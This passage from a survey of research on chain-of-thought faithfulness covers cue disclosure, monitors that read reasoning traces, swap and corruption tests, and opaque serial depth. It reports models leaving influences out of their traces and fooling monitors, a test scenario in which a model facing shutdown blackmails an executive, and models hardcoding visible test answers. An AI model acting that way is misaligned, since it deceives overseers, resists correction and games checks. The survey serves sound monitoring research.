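Models disclosed the cue more often when it pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one. *Lie to Me* cites a more extreme example from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A likely reason is that a misleading cue, unlike a helpful one, conflicts with the model's own reasoning, and resolving the conflict takes a sentence or two.

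Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest instead that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to use. They tested models on two sets of photographs with misleading associations. In Waterbirds, models cited the misleading background in 41% to 94% of the relevant cases. In CelebA, models had to say whether a celebrity was blond, and the misleading cue was gender. Many chains of thought mentioned gender, but almost none gave it as a reason for the answer about hair color.

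This supports their idea but complicates their conclusion about training. On Waterbirds, the six models without reasoning training had disclosure rates of 41% to 88%, similar to the 70% to 88% for the four trained by reinforcement learning. A model describing a bird photograph will naturally mention the water, so it needs no special training to cite it.

Young's results are harder to reconcile with the idea, because his models disclosed a stolen answer key more than any other cue, and a stolen key is hardly a reasonable source. Perhaps models are more likely to disclose a cue that looks like good evidence. A stolen key is improper to use but probably correct, so a model can easily use it to argue for an answer, which it can't do with the thickness of a box.

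### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Balasubramanian and colleagues also found traces they call inconsistent, in which accurate reasoning points to the correct answer but the final answer is the other one. One trace describes a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then gives the refrigerator as the closer object. An inconsistent trace for the pens problem would be "24 minus 5 is 19. The answer is 15."

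A trace that contradicts the final answer can still disclose the cue. Another model's trace showed that the desk could not be closer than the pillow, but then gave the hint as the reason for choosing the desk. When the trace doesn't mention the cue, the contradiction is the only sign that something outside the written reasoning affected the answer.

Inconsistent traces were more common when the cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the researchers propose using them as a warning of hidden influence. But GPT-4.1 also labeled a trace inconsistent if the model reasoned correctly and then wrote the wrong option letter, which can happen without any cue. Inconsistencies were also rarer with image cues, where disclosure was already low and a warning would have been most useful.

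A model can also avoid a contradiction by changing its description of the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies conversations in which a user insists on a wrong belief about a picture, and its scoring instructions separate two kinds of response. In an "evidence-free reversal", the model reasons correctly from the picture, then adopts the user's answer without citing anything new in the image. In "visual corruption", it describes the picture in a way that fits the user's belief. The second kind can read as a coherent argument, like the version of the pens problem with five pens in each box, so a reader would have to look at the picture to find the error.

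### Can a reader detect an unknown cue?

In the tests so far, the judge knew which cue to look for, but someone reading a trace in ordinary use usually doesn't. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this knowledge matters. It used mathematics problems whose image contained the entire question and added a text hint suggesting a wrong option. A model that followed the hint was relying on text even though the image had everything it needed.

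The study tested two ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models and two Qwen3-VL reasoning models, running each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without. The analysis covered only problems that a model usually got right without the hint. The hint's total effect was the difference in how often the model chose the hinted option with and without the hint.

Another model then monitored the traces under two sets of instructions. The hint monitor was given the hint and judged whether it had influenced the answer. The modality monitor wasn't told about the hint and judged whether the answer was based on the image. The score combines how often a monitor detects a real influence with how often it correctly finds none. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.25.

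The hint monitor generally did better on the reasoning models, which were more likely to mention the hint. The modality monitor did better on the ordinary models because their short traces made contradictions easy to spot. One ordinary model calculated an angle of 55°, found that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The hint monitor classified the hint as ignored, while the modality monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the picture.

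Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent traces can hide a reliance on text. Their printed example doesn't show this very well, because the reliance is plain in the trace. A reasoning model correctly derives 2√3 from the diagram, then writes that the professor gave a different answer and adopts it. The modality monitor mistakenly called the response visually grounded, although it was instructed to reject answers that contradict the observations from the image. A stronger monitor might do better, but GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same when the researchers tried it on one hint and two models.

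They also moved the hints from the prompt into the image. For most hints, this had little effect on their influence or the monitors' scores. The exception was a subtle hint that looked like a line of debugging output, which had little effect in the prompt but changed answers when it appeared in the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues, by contrast, found that models disclosed written hints less often when the hints were in the image. The two studies used different models and questions, so it isn't clear that putting a cue in an image makes it harder to detect.

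### A cue can influence the reasoning without becoming a step

Low disclosure rates don't prove that models invent their explanations after choosing an answer. *Thought Branches* proposes that a cue often "nudges" many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step again. The model would then have no obvious place to mention the cue, because no single sentence depends on it.

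*Thought Branches* supports this with an experiment on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The researchers found 40 questions on which a professor's opinion made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt that left out the professor's opinion, had the model complete it 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The model gave the professor's answer more often as they copied more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

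So the written reasoning helped carry the cue's influence, even into a prompt without the cue. But the gradual increase is weaker evidence of nudging than it seems, because any trace that ends in a particular answer tends to make that answer more likely as more of the trace is included, whether or not a cue affected it. Better evidence is that the word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a cue, which suggests that it reconsidered its reasoning less. The experiment also can't show how common nudging is, because the researchers chose the questions and traces to study this effect.

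Zaman and Srivastava looked for a related sign that silence means an incomplete explanation. If a model leaves out a cue only because one trace can't contain everything, some of its other traces should mention it. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* that changed to the cued answer. If *c* of these disclose the cue, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one disclosure is

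faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They average this over the questions. For the professor's opinion, it reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16 for Google's small Gemma 3 model but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. For metadata and black squares, it hardly rose in any of the three.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the increase fits incomplete explanations better than occasional honesty, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. If each trace had only a 13% chance of disclosing the cue, 16 traces would include at least one disclosure 89% of the time, whatever the reason the others omitted it. Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked as disclosing the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the real disclosures. These errors would roughly cancel out in a simple disclosure rate, but under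 faithful@*k*, wrongly marking one of 16 traces is enough to count as a success.

Nudging still seems plausible, and it is a good reason not to call a trace fabricated just because it doesn't mention the cue. But whether the model invented its argument or was nudged into it, the reader lacks the information needed to judge the answer. Suppose someone asks a model to check the professor's answer to the pens problem, and the professor's opinion nudges the model toward 15. If the reasoning doesn't mention this, the answer looks like independent confirmation, and the reader counts the professor's opinion twice.

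### Distractors give no reason to cite

The disclosure rate works less well for pure distractors. A professor's opinion is at least a possible reason for choosing 15, so a rationale can cite it. The age of Anna's sister is not a reason for any answer, and a rationale that includes "24 minus 9 is 15" already shows where the mistake came from. If a judge also required the rationale to cite her age as the reason, it would count an accurate record of the error as unfaithful.

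Correcting for chance is also harder with most distractors than with cues. A cue identifies one answer in advance, so the tester can count how often a neutral sentence leads to the same answer. Most distractors can cause many different errors, so the tester can't easily separate the mistakes they caused from ordinary ones.

Dhoot and colleagues' calculated cues point to one answer, as a professor's opinion does, but a model usually has to use them in a written step, as it does with the sister's age. When a model has to use a distractor in a written step, the share of steps that use it is a better measure than the disclosure rate.

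## Did the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Suppose two models answer 15 to the distracted pens problem and write "24 minus 9 is 15", but only one of them got its answer by writing the subtraction. If their texts also match on the clean prompt, their drift scores will all be identical. To tell the models apart, a tester has to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

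### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several tests of this kind on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing chains of thought that averaged four sentences.

In one test, the researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three didn't change it. In another test, they inserted a mistake into the chain and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

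Each score below is how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Question set | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
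| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the written reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a tester can't use the accuracy gain to judge how much an answer depends on the reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, the reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without writing anything.

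The researchers also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, to check whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation. Accuracy didn't improve. Zaman and Srivastava later replaced traces with a single "..." in cases where a cue had changed the answer but the trace never mentioned the cue. In two larger models, this changed the answer again in up to 72% of cases when the cue was a set of black squares. When the cue was metadata, the answer almost never changed again, except for one model on one dataset. So some answers depended on the trace even though it never mentioned the cue.

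Low dependence doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful. A model that can answer an easy science question without writing out its reasoning may still give an accurate account of how it reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning and compare it with the text.

### Reasoning models repair damaged text

Inserting a mistake is a less reliable test of reasoning models, because they often notice the mistake. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine open models and 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They stopped each trace at one of five points, altered it in one of seven ways, and had the model continue from there eight times. Most models still usually reached the right answer.

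One alteration placed a distractor, a paragraph from Wikipedia, in the reasoning instead of the prompt. After a passage about slavery in the United States, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it. But recovering could make the reasoning much longer. QwQ-32B's traces grew by 167% after a Wikipedia paragraph, compared with 8% after a correct step written by another model.

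An answer that stays the same under this treatment may still depend on the text, since a model has to process a wrong step to reject it. When the researchers inserted unrelated reasoning early in a trace, adding the single word "Wait" after it raised the share of logic problems that models usually solved by about 20 percentage points. To test whether an answer depends on a particular trace, a tester should therefore ask for the answer immediately, because letting the model keep writing measures whether it can recover.

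Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that paraphrasing a chain of thought hardly affected accuracy. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased traces, however, the models lost accuracy more consistently than after any other alteration. They also expressed less doubt afterwards and usually reasoned for less time. A trace can therefore influence the answer through its tone as well as its stated steps.

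### When does the answer form?

Asking for an answer at many points along a trace shows when the model settles on one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal values. A separate monitor model read the partial trace and reported whether the text so far indicated an answer.

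On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three accuracies started near chance and rose together. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the two benchmarks was much smaller (0.435 and 0.227), so a model's text can lag behind its internal answer even on hard questions.

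*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mainly on commonsense and analytical questions. Smaller models trained on R1's output changed their answers in 65% of cases. Models trained directly to reason did so in 24% of cases, about the same as ordinary chat models (25%), although their changes were more often corrections.

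For problems that a model solves only some of the time, its chance of success from each point in the trace is more informative. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this chance the potential:

potential = P(correct final answer | prompt, trace so far)

The researchers estimated each partial trace's potential, the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from that point, by having the model finish the trace 128 times. On AIME 2024 problems, the potential often jumped when a trace reached a key insight and fell when it went off on a tangent. In 20% of the correct traces from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the potential stayed near zero until very late. In those traces, the model had usually guessed, and its answer depended little on the reasoning before it. None of Qwen3-32B's correct traces showed this pattern.

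A step can be necessary even if the potential stays flat. For example, a model may need to write out a long multiplication but get it right every time, so the potential would not rise when it writes that step.

To apply forced answers to the pens problem, a tester could ask the model for an answer just before the subtraction. If the model already gives 15, the written "24 minus 9" came too late to cause the mistake, though it may still describe the mistake accurately. If the model gives 19 then and 15 afterwards, the written step probably changed the answer.

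### Swapping the traces

A swap test measures how much of a distractor's harm passes through the written reasoning. The tester first collects reasoning traces for the clean and distracted versions of each problem, then pairs each version of the prompt with each kind of trace and has the model answer immediately. Rodionov and colleagues' resampling test did part of this by keeping the trace fixed and changing the prompt.

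The tester should cut each trace before the result appears. In the pens problem, the cut would come after "24 minus 9 is". Lanham and colleagues noted that models almost always state their answer in the last steps. If the trace ends with "so 15 pens are left", the model can just copy the 15, and nearly all of the harm will seem to come through the trace. Idis's attention-blocking test had a similar weakness, because the blocked words could include the model's conclusion.

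Suppose the test gives these accuracies, which are invented:

| | Clean trace | Distracted trace |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 90% | 66% |
| Distracted prompt | 86% | 60% |

The distractor lowers accuracy by 30 points in all, from 90% to 60%. To divide up this loss, the tester can change the prompt first and the trace second:

loss that bypasses the trace = 90 − 86 = 4 points

loss that passes through the trace = 86 − 60 = 26 points

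Changing the trace first gives a slightly different division:

loss that passes through the trace = 90 − 66 = 24 points

loss that bypasses the trace = 66 − 60 = 6 points

The results differ because the effect of the prompt depends on the trace that follows it. The distracted prompt lowers the score by 4 points with a clean trace but by 6 with a distracted one, perhaps because the sister's age does more harm when the reasoning has already gone wrong. Neither order is more correct, so the tester should report both. In both orders here, between 80% and 87% of the loss passes through the trace.

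The two orders can also give very different results. If both mixed pairs scored 88% while the other two stayed at 90% and 60%, the trace would account for 28 points in one order and 2 in the other. The distractor would do serious harm only when it affected both the prompt and the trace, so a single percentage would not describe its effect well.

Measuring small effects requires many answers. With 200 independent answers in each cell, the 4-point direct loss would have a margin of error of about 6 points. With 2,000, the margin would be about 2 points, but the margin for the 2-point gap between the two orders would still be nearly 4 points.

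Zaman and Srivastava ran a similar test with cues, measuring the probability of the cued answer instead of accuracy. They measured the direct effect by adding the cue to the prompt and keeping the clean trace, and the indirect effect by keeping the clean prompt and swapping in the trace written with the cue. Because both effects are measured from the clean prompt and clean trace, this method would give a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 24 in the example above, leaving 2 points unassigned.

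When the cue was a professor's opinion, traces that never mentioned it still made the cued answer more likely in all three small models tested. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was larger for black squares. With metadata, however, the traces Qwen3-32B wrote with the cue made the cued answer less likely when they followed a clean prompt. The direct and indirect effects can therefore point in opposite directions, which measuring only the total effect would not reveal.

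### Measuring the flow of information

A swap test needs a distractor or cue that the tester has chosen in advance. In May 2026, Jia and colleagues proposed a framework that doesn't. It treats faithful reasoning as information that flows from the prompt *P* to the trace *C* and then to the answer *A*, without a shortcut from *P* to *A*. It has three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough information to determine the answer, so the uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
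- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

If a model writes "24 minus 5 is 19" but answers with the professor's 15, completeness fails, because the prompt still helps predict the 15 once the trace is known.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to an outside model and calculating how uncertain it is about the answer. For completeness, they block attention from the answer to the prompt and compare the model's answer probabilities with and without the block:

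direct effect = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Blocking attention to the trace instead measures necessity.

Their second method uses gradients. For each token *t*, they calculate *g*ₜ, which is how strongly a tiny change in the token's internal representation would affect the model's loss on its answer. The direct effect is then the prompt's share of the total:

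direct share = (sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt) / (sum of *g*ₜ over prompt, trace and answer)

The trace's share of the total measures necessity. If the sums are 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer, the prompt's share is 20% and the trace's is 60%. Because these are sums over tokens, a trace can get a larger share just by being longer.

The researchers checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so 54.3% of the time. Qwen scored as more faithful on the uncertainty and gradient measures, as expected, but as less faithful on the attention measure of necessity. The attention measure of completeness was unstable when a model was almost certain of its answer.

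This validation is weak because a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. It also uses disclosure of a hint as the standard for faithfulness, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

The attention block is also limited because it only stops the model from attending to the prompt directly when it answers. The model still attends to the prompt while processing the trace, so the trace tokens' internal values can carry information that isn't in the text. A professor's opinion could influence the answer this way without being mentioned in the trace. A swap test avoids this problem because it moves only the trace's words to the new prompt.

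Jia and colleagues also used the framework in training, and those results are more convincing. One of their methods, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. In an arithmetic task with hints that were right 75% of the time, a model with ordinary training learned to follow the hints but rarely mentioned them. With each of the researchers' four methods, the model mentioned the hints much more often. The researchers then altered the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. After ordinary training, the answer was more sensitive to the copy in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, it was about equally sensitive to both copies or more sensitive to the copy in the trace, so the mentions did affect the answer.

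Training with CoT Gradient made shortcuts easier to see but didn't remove them. In a code-repair task, models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, often because they had hardcoded the visible answers in a lookup table. The table usually appeared in the trace with CoT Gradient, but almost never after ordinary training, when the traces described general debugging instead.

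### Corrupting a single step

To find which steps matter, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered one step at a time and measured the model's loss of confidence. In one example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", removed all the later steps, and looked at the model's answer margin, its lead for the correct answer over the best wrong one. Their measure is

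lost confidence = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50. The researchers also divide each margin by a constant for the model, but this constant cancels out of the formula.

| Model | Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
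| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models solved at least 99% of both kinds of problem, so accuracy did not reveal these differences. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that its written logic was a rationalization with no causal role, but a model that ignored the text would score about 0. Gemma's confidence changed a great deal when the text changed, and it rose when the text got worse. As the researchers also suggest, the correct chain may have interfered with an answer the model could already give.

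Each corrupted chain replaces one step with an error and omits the later steps, so the scores combine the effects of both changes. A high score may come partly from the missing steps. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may mean the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer. Comparing each corrupted chain with a correct chain cut at the same point would separate the effect of the error from that of the missing steps.

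They also report that steps stop mattering after a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain. But in their results, the horizon ranges from 63% for DeepSeek-Coder in arithmetic to 100% for two models in logic, so it is not a reliable place to stop reading a trace.

### Text the model would not have written

Transplanted text can be so out of place that a model ignores it. *Thought Branches* found this in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other traces had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model produced when the researchers resampled from that point had much larger effects, and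 sometimes eliminated blackmail.

A swap test can put a distracted trace that says "the sister's age does not matter" after a clean prompt that mentions no sister. If the model then ignores the trace and works from the question, the test will understate the trace's influence. If the mismatch itself causes errors, the test may overstate it. Using the neutral prompt described earlier, in which the sister is at home today, reduces this problem because the neutral and distracted prompts both mention her. Swapping traces between the clean and neutral prompts would also show how much the swap itself lowers accuracy.

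Models can sometimes use reasoning written by another model. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace could help a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed. Von Recum and colleagues saw less benefit: a 1.5-billion-parameter model usually solved 67.1% of problems when it continued QwQ-32B's altered traces and 65.3% when it continued its own. But they had chosen problems that every model could already solve, which left less room for a better start to help.

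### A hidden cause of both the trace and the answer

A distractor could change both the trace and the answer without the trace affecting the answer. For example, the sister's age might activate something inside the model that favors subtracting 9, leading to both the written subtraction and the answer 15. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives some evidence of such shared causes. It identified internal features involved in both reasoning and prediction, and found that intervening on them had similar effects whether the model reasoned first or answered directly.

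The swap test addresses much of this problem. When a distracted trace follows a clean prompt, the model recomputes its internal values from a prompt that doesn't mention a sister. If accuracy still falls from 90% to 66%, the words in the trace must have caused the drop. This doesn't prove that the original run needed those words, because the hidden cause might have been enough on its own. The opposite swap tests that possibility by pairing the distracted prompt with a clean trace. The hidden cause can still act, but accuracy is 86%, so in this example it does little harm without the distracted text.

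*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard for concluding that a model reasons through its visible text. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, the same amount of text without that content should not have the same effect, and the model should not have settled on its answer internally before writing the text. A swap test covers only the first condition. The second requires a filler control, and the third requires probes like those Boppana and colleagues used.

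### An influential trace can still be inaccurate

An answer can depend on a trace that misstates where the answer came from. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked models' confidence in the cued option during reasoning, in cases where the cue had changed the answer. In two small models trained on R1's output, confidence often rose steadily through traces that never acknowledged the cue. In reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, confidence was often high from the start and barely changed, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. The less faithful traces influenced the answer more than the more faithful ones did.

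*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested the influence of written reasoning more directly by inserting hints into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. It compared 30,000 responses written after a hint with 15,000 written without one. As its title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the responses, but the models did not report this effect.

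A swap test can't detect whether the written reasoning shows the reader where a mistake came from. In the pens problem, "24 minus 9 is" and the misreading "4 boxes of 5 pens is 20, and 20 minus 5 is" could both lead a model to answer 15 after a clean prompt, and so get the same score. But if a professor's suggestion had caused the misreading, only the first would show where the mistake came from.

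## How far can a written rationale serve as evidence of a model's reasoning?

A reader can check "24 minus 5 is 19" against the pens problem without knowing how the model arrived at 19. Similarly, a textbook explanation may help a doctor verify a diagnosis that a model copied from similar cases. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that chains of thought can help people communicate with a model and check its work, but they object to treating the text as evidence of how the model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought presented the text as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

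Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the answer and disclose every relevant cause. Requiring sound steps departs from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because it rules out an unsound step even when that step exactly records what the model did. Barez and colleagues still allow a chain of thought to leave out parts of the computation. But when a cue changes the answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, they consider the chain of thought a rationalization, while Zaman and Srivastava think it may only be incomplete.

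A written rationale may not match a language model's computation because the model does many things in parallel, while a text lists one step after another. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Features that calculate sums worked alongside a kind of lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

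Levy and colleagues also question whether a model uses words in the same sense as a reader would. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones, storing them as it goes. It needs every number in the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to get 42, but few people would call that list an explanation of how it got there, because the list leaves out all the multiplication and addition. A program could also add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The stored list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a reader but work just as well for the program.

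Some evidence suggests that models use phrases like "I need to reconsider this approach" in their ordinary sense, though in principle a model could use them as a code for something unrelated. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where their probes also detected a large change in the model's confidence, but their results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same point in the trace. A code that depended on exact wording should fail when someone paraphrases the text. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' tests, though it did more harm to the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may bias models toward using words in their ordinary senses.

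Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that most supposed tests of faithfulness only compare a model's outputs with one another, and so measure whether those outputs are consistent. This criticism applies to both answer flips and explanation drift, because the tester compares two answers or two texts without observing the model's computation.

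### Stable rationales and changed ones

Haiku's addition shows that a model's explanations can be consistent and still misdescribe how it reached its answer. Suppose a tester adds the age of Anna's sister to the question about 36 and 59. The model may well use the same lookup table as before and again describe carrying the one. The answer would be 95 both times and the drift would be zero, but both rationales would be unfaithful.

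A rationale can also change completely and remain faithful. On the clean pens problem, a model might write "4 times 6 is 24, and 24 minus 5 is 19". On the distracted version, it might write "Five pens come out of one box, which leaves 1 pen there and three full boxes. 3 times 6 is 18, and 1 more is 19". If the model used a different method each time, both texts are accurate, yet measures based on word overlap or step labels would still show a large drift. Even drift significantly above the noise floor would show only that the sister's age affected which method the model chose.

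### Contradictory answers and broken rules

Comparing two outputs can reveal more when no single way of reasoning could produce both. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions without adding any cue or distractor. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the printed example it compared the two hemispheres. When the researchers swapped the places, it still answered no, now incorrectly, in 126 of 200 runs. The printed rationale for that answer argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each rationale sounds reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison the first relied on.

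The full test had 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as locations and the release dates of films, and 15 leading models answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward yes or toward no across the whole group of similar questions.
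- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). Some of these cases may be due to chance. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

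The contradictions don't prove that the models chose an answer first and justified it afterwards. Rewording a question may cause a model to recall different facts, such as another release date for the same film, and its rationale may accurately show how it reasoned from them. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalization more likely, partly because their probes found some of the bias inside the model before it began to reason, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. They call what they measure "behavioural faithfulness" because a model could pass the test even if its rationale misrepresented its internal computation.

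A model can also contradict its own stated rule. *When to Call an Apple Red* asked five vision-language models how much of an object must be a certain color to count as that color. It then asked them to name the color of objects and plain shapes in line drawings that ranged from uncolored to fully colored. In one case, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white, and called it red. It broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical color.

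People also broke their stated rules. Those who gave a threshold at the start set it at 60% on average, but they switched to the color name at about 33%. The researchers attribute this gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is colored. They argue that overestimation doesn't explain the models' violations, but that is clear only for GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, which estimated the colored share accurately. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate it, so misjudgment may explain some of their violations.

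The comparison between objects and plain shapes is more convincing. When the amount of visible color was matched, models followed their stated rules less often for objects in their typical colors than for shapes. The gap ranged from 5.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, while people showed no clear gap. Four of the models named a color for 15% to 25% of the object drawings that contained no color. Knowledge of objects' typical colors, such as red for apples, evidently influenced these answers, though the stated rules were based only on the share of colored pixels.

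The rules also changed with the picture. For objects with a typical color, Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold rose from 30% for uncolored drawings to over 60% for fully colored ones. The model seems to have generated a rule for each picture instead of applying a fixed one.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

Comparing two places or naming an apple's color takes little or no written work. The case for relying on reasoning traces is much stronger when a model can't do the task without writing out its work. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) makes this case with the most evidence. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 math problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a model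 that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

Some clues took work to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR checked in advance which clues each model could decode without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that required writing, it found only three traces that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of decoding it.

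This is a looser standard than the disclosure rate. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace passes if it works out 23, even if it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The results therefore support using a trace as evidence of the model's calculations, but much less as evidence of where the inputs came from. Dhoot and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they tested newer models with calculated cues.

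METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could tell that a model had used a clue from the problem, the trace and the answer, without seeing the clue itself. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that did not. Even for clues that the models could decode without writing out their reasoning, o3 identified about 99% of the runs that used them, so an incomplete trace can still be very informative.

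The monitor would be less useful if clue use were rare. If 1 run in 100 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. The difficulty of the problems may also have helped the monitor, since a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real derivation. When a professor's suggestion leads a model to misread the pens problem, there is no missing derivation to raise suspicion.

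Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more formal version of the argument. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that it can carry out without producing readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that this depth is at most

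11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, so a computation that needs a much longer chain has to pass through the written tokens.

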